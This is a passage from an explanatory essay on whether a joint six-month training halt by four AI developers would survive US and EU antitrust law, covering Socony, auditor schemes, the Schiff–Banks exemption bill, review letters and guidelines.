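Judges in the United States and Europe would struggle to decide whether a six-month halt makes the world safer, so the four developers might prefer to leave that decision to a government that approves the halt or an expert auditor that calls for it. Government approval can make a halt lawful, but only in a form that the law recognises, and informal encouragement from an official is not enough. An auditor can strengthen the developers' case, but they would still have made promises to one another.

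### What friendly officials did for the oil companies

The earlier buying programmes in *Socony* had government approval under the National Industrial Recovery Act, and the federal official in charge of the industry was a party to at least one of the contracts. The companies ran their 1935 programme without such approval, and the trial judge excluded their evidence that officials had encouraged it.

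The U.S. Supreme Court saw no error in this. Officials might have "winked at" the buying, but Congress had specified the only way companies could obtain immunity. If such tacit approval were enough, "virtual volunteers" would make national policy instead of Congress and the people it had authorized. It also didn't matter that the programme might have served the general aims of the Recovery Act. Even formal approval would have protected the companies only until the Act expired in June 1935, and they kept buying well into 1936.

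Government officials had allegedly encouraged the companies, but the government still prosecuted them. Its lawyers told the jury that the government's highest officials wanted a conviction.

Suppose the president calls the heads of the four AI developers and urges them to halt training for six months, and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tells a reporter that the agency won't object. Federal enforcers would probably leave the developers alone while those officials remained in office. But Congress has not given either official the power to exempt a halt informally. Subscribers and state attorneys general could sue immediately, and a later administration could also sue.

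A request from the White House could still help developers that had signed nothing. If each stopped because the president asked, rather than because its rivals promised to stop too, there might be no agreement to challenge. The developers in the example halt could not use that defence because they signed a document. Informal government support is not much more useful in Europe. A government task force backed the Irish beef processors, but they still had to defend their plan under the exemption.

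Congress has created at least one formal approval process that might apply. In his 2025 paper, Felstead suggests further study of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make voluntary agreements "to help provide for the national defense" with the president's approval. Companies that carry out such an agreement may have a special defence against antitrust claims. This would meet the objection in *Socony*, because the approval would come through a process Congress chose. But the president has rejected the idea of slowing down, and the developers would have to persuade him that a halt on training helps to defend the country.

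### Four ways to organise a pause

The antitrust risk also depends on who makes the commitment to stop. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of its scheme, ranging from no commitment to a legal duty.

In the voluntary version, developers publish the results of their safety tests before releasing a model, and outsiders press them to pause if the results are alarming. Felstead sees little antitrust risk here because the developers have made no agreement. To avoid creating one, the scheme's designers suggest that developers make their commitments independently and not mention plans to pause when they warn one another about a dangerous capability. This is sensible legal advice, but it means a developer cannot be sure its rivals will stop.

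Developers would also have to be careful about what they say in public. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the subscribers based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's and Altman's remarks about an antitrust waiver.

The second version is a contract among the developers. They hire a third party to run the tests. If a model fails, its developer notifies the others, and they pause until the model meets agreed safety thresholds. The developers monitor one another, a developer that breaks the contract pays a penalty, and independent arbitrators settle disputes. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would apply the per se rule to this version.

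In the third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. The auditor tests every frontier model, tells all the developers when one fails, and decides when they may resume. *Coordinated Pausing* favours this version as the best compromise between usefulness and feasibility. It also suggests that separate agreements with a third party might avoid the antitrust problem, but disclaims expertise in antitrust law.

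Felstead is less optimistic. He finds the shared auditor "more defensible" than a direct agreement, but points out that one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Using separate contracts is also a weak defence in American law, because a court can treat them as one agreement among all the developers if each signs on the understanding that its rivals will sign the same terms.

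In the fourth version, a regulator oversees a law that requires developers to test their models and pause when one fails. Felstead sees no antitrust violation in obeying such a law.

From the first version to the third, the pause becomes more reliable, but the evidence of an agreement also becomes stronger. This is the quagmire that Felstead describes. The legal requirement avoids it because the law compels each developer to stop and the regulator makes sure the others do too, so the developers no longer need promises from one another.

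### What an auditor can and cannot do

An independent auditor would address some worries about a joint pause. *Coordinated Pausing* warns that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors, while a lagging one might want a pause to catch up. Either would find it harder to bring about an unjustified pause if an outsider ran the tests. The auditor could also keep each company's technical secrets from the others, much as the consultant in the washing machine case reported only industry totals.

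In the example halt, the auditor has a much smaller job. The developers have already decided when to stop and for how long, and the auditor only checks that they comply. Auditing makes cheating harder, which is good for safety if the halt itself is, but cartels also need a way to detect cheating.

Letting the auditor decide whether to stop would help more. Felstead thinks objective tests that leave no room for discretion could support a plausible argument for the rule of reason. But he compares the scheme with products that cannot exist unless competitors cooperate, such as league sport, and developers can build frontier models without cooperating with their competitors.

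In a footnote, he also asks whether a shared auditor could count as one of the standards organisations that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects from the per se rule. An auditor hired by the four developers would have trouble qualifying, because the Act covers organisations whose procedures are open, balance different interests, and provide for due process, appeals and consensus. Even if the auditor qualified, the developers would remain unprotected.

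A joint pause also restricts companies that an ordinary safety standard would not. If toaster manufacturers adopt a fire test, a company whose toaster catches fire must redesign it, while companies whose toasters pass can keep making them. Under the shared-auditor scheme, one failure would stop every manufacturer of similar toasters, including those that had passed.

The developers could remove that feature by having the auditor publish a test, certify the models that pass and leave each developer to decide what to do about a failure. Business customers and insurers might then insist on certification. This looks much more like ordinary standard-setting, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason to it. But a developer whose model failed could keep training, so the developers would have given up the joint halt to make the arrangement easier to defend.

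### The difference between an order and a permission

Felstead calls an act of Congress the cleanest solution. If Congress ordered developers to stop when their models reached a stated level of capability, "the antitrust problem would largely fall away". Subscribers could still sue over a private agreement that went further than the law. For example, if the law prohibited training runs above a certain size and the four developers agreed to stop at half that size, they would have to defend the extra restriction themselves.

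The Dutch coal plants show how much a government order can matter. Government standards closed the plants after competition law had blocked the producers' own agreement to do so.

Congress could instead permit developers to agree on a halt without requiring one. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed this on July 23, 2026, in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Schiff's office presents the bill mainly as a way to fight distillation, in which foreign companies copy a model's abilities by training on its answers (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* likewise emphasises cyberattacks and Chinese competitors.

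The bill would allow much more than sharing information about foreign copying. Under Section 3(a)(2), companies could agree to delay or limit the "development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI if they met two main conditions. Their only purpose would have to be reducing one of the security risks defined in the bill. Before starting, they would also have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

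The defined risks include help with making biological or nuclear weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human control. They also include AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of those harms. The example halt would not yet qualify, because "catastrophic risk" is too vague and the developers have not notified anyone, but their lawyers could fix both problems fairly easily.

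Proving an exclusive purpose would be harder. The bill allows "not more than an insubstantial part" of the action to serve any other purpose. The developers would have to prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and with an exclusive purpose. Unlike in *Socony*, the parties' reasons would decide the case, and the most important evidence would be the profit forecasts and internal messages that current law mostly treats as irrelevant to a defence. A developer that wanted both safety and relief from an expensive race might lose its protection even if the halt was well designed.

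The bill would require the developers to give notice of a halt, but they would not need permission or have to wait for a reply. The attorney general could ask a court to stop the halt if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the government showed that the halt was likely to increase the overall risk. The second ground would cover a halt that mainly helped less careful rivals catch up. The government could not stop a qualifying halt just because customers lost too much, so a judge would not have to repeat Congress's weighing of safety against competition.

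Subscribers could still sue, because the exemption is a defence that the developers must prove in court. If they proved it, the suit would fail, but they might first have to hand over documents and go through a trial. The bill's definition of antitrust laws also covers state laws to the extent that they are consistent with federal ones, which would make it harder for state attorneys general to get around the exemption. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so customers might not learn about the halt from the notice.

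In June, Representative Bob Latta offered an earlier draft, the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which gave the authorities more control. It required notice to the FTC as well as the attorney general, and either could remove the immunity by deciding that the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". It protected exchanges of information and assistance to coordinate a delay, whereas the Senate bill expressly protects agreements to delay.

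The Schiff–Banks bill in the Senate is broader than the amendment Felstead (2026) proposed in March in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. That amendment would extend the research law to limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, through a process that is transparent, temporary and open to review. The Senate bill doesn't limit how long a halt or the exemption can last, and it keeps the notices confidential. Its strict purpose test partly makes up for this, but companies could begin a halt for safety and continue it because it had become convenient. An expiry date and regular review would guard against that better than an initial promise about motives.

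The Senate referred the bill, S. 5105, to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies earlier in the year in the annual defence policy legislation, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

### Letters and guidelines

Under existing law, the developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review of their proposed arrangement. The Department would reply that it does not currently intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead's 2025 paper found no legal barrier to AI developers making such a request. It suggested that they might not ask because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before.

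Even a favourable letter describes only the department's present intentions, which can change, and it does not stop subscribers or states from suing. A letter would be more useful for joint testing than for a halt, because joint testing is probably lawful already and the developers mainly need reassurance.

General guidelines have similar limits. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements they considered very unlikely to do harm. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research when at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for it. A halt by four developers with 90% of the market would fall outside both zones, because their combined share is too high and a halt is not joint research.

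The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into new ones, and Felstead reports that several commenters asked them to protect safety work among AI developers. New guidelines could reassure companies about shared tests or reports of dangerous incidents. But they would not bind judges or private plaintiffs, and a later administration could withdraw them just as easily.

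The European Commission could offer more but would not have to. The washing machine makers obtained a formal exemption under an old system in which companies notified the Commission of their agreements in advance. Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify. The Commission can answer a new question in an informal guidance letter, and will not normally fine a company that relies on the letter in good faith. But neither the letter nor the Horizontal Guidelines bind national courts, where customers can claim damages.

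The Commission can also formally declare, on its own initiative and in the public interest, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. National courts may not contradict such a decision, so it would protect the developers much better than a letter, although the EU courts could still annul it. An American exemption would not protect them in Europe, so they could be safe from lawsuits by American subscribers and still face a European investigation over the same halt.

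| Form of government support | Whom it binds | Could customers still sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Informal encouragement | Nobody | Yes |
| US law requiring a halt | Developers and US courts | Only over promises that go beyond the law |
| Schiff–Banks exemption, if enacted | US courts, once developers prove they qualify | Yes, but the suit fails if they qualify |
| Agreement under Section 708 | US courts, if the special defence applies | Yes, but developers may have a defence |
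| Justice Department review letter | Nobody | Yes |
| New US guidelines | Nobody, though they guide the agencies | Yes |
| European guidelines or guidance letter | The Commission, but not the courts | Yes |
| Formal European decision that Article 101 does not apply | National courts and authorities | Only with little chance of success, unless the EU courts annul it |

### Who wants an exemption?

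Accounts differ on how much the companies are asking for. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver, but according to Law360, AI companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Ferguson may be open to new guidelines, since he opposed withdrawing the old ones. But the administration has already dismissed the request for an exemption, so the developers would be unwise to rely on a favourable review letter from it.

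Some opponents of an exemption still want the companies to talk about safety. Hanley and Rao, for example, offer a way to structure those talks until better leadership arrives in Washington. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, written from the perspective of company counsel, argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of joint testing and security research, but it is much harder to believe of a joint halt.

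In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most rejected a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One respondent suggested that a standard-setting organisation might deal with safety under existing law. Another warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". At least one was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination.

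The sharpest objection was to weighing safety against competition at all. One respondent said that *Professional Engineers* arguably bars agencies and courts from offsetting harm to competition with other benefits, and that the agencies lack the expertise to do it. The respondent added that if the agencies accepted safety as a reason, they might have to accept any other social goal that was popular at the time. The respondent preferred guidance to an exemption because the agencies could revise guidance more easily if the technology changed.

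The objection is strong against asking a judge to approve the example halt, but it also counts against the respondent's own solution. The agencies can explain how the law treats shared tests without weighing safety against anything. To approve a halt on large training runs, they would have to conclude that the added safety was worth the lost competition, which is the judgment the respondent says they should not make. They would also have to explain why they told a Texas court in 2025 that protecting the climate was no defence for cutting coal output.

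Congress may make that judgment, but the experts mostly doubt that it would write a good exemption. One feared that a single statutory rule for every case would be incoherent, and another that short-term politics would shape it. These worries are fair for a bill that depends so heavily on proving companies' intent. They apply less to a law that orders developers to stop at a stated point, because the developers' motives would then hardly matter. One expert who opposed an exemption wanted something close to such a law, with the government regulating AI in advance, because the major developers had shown that they would not put safety first on their own.
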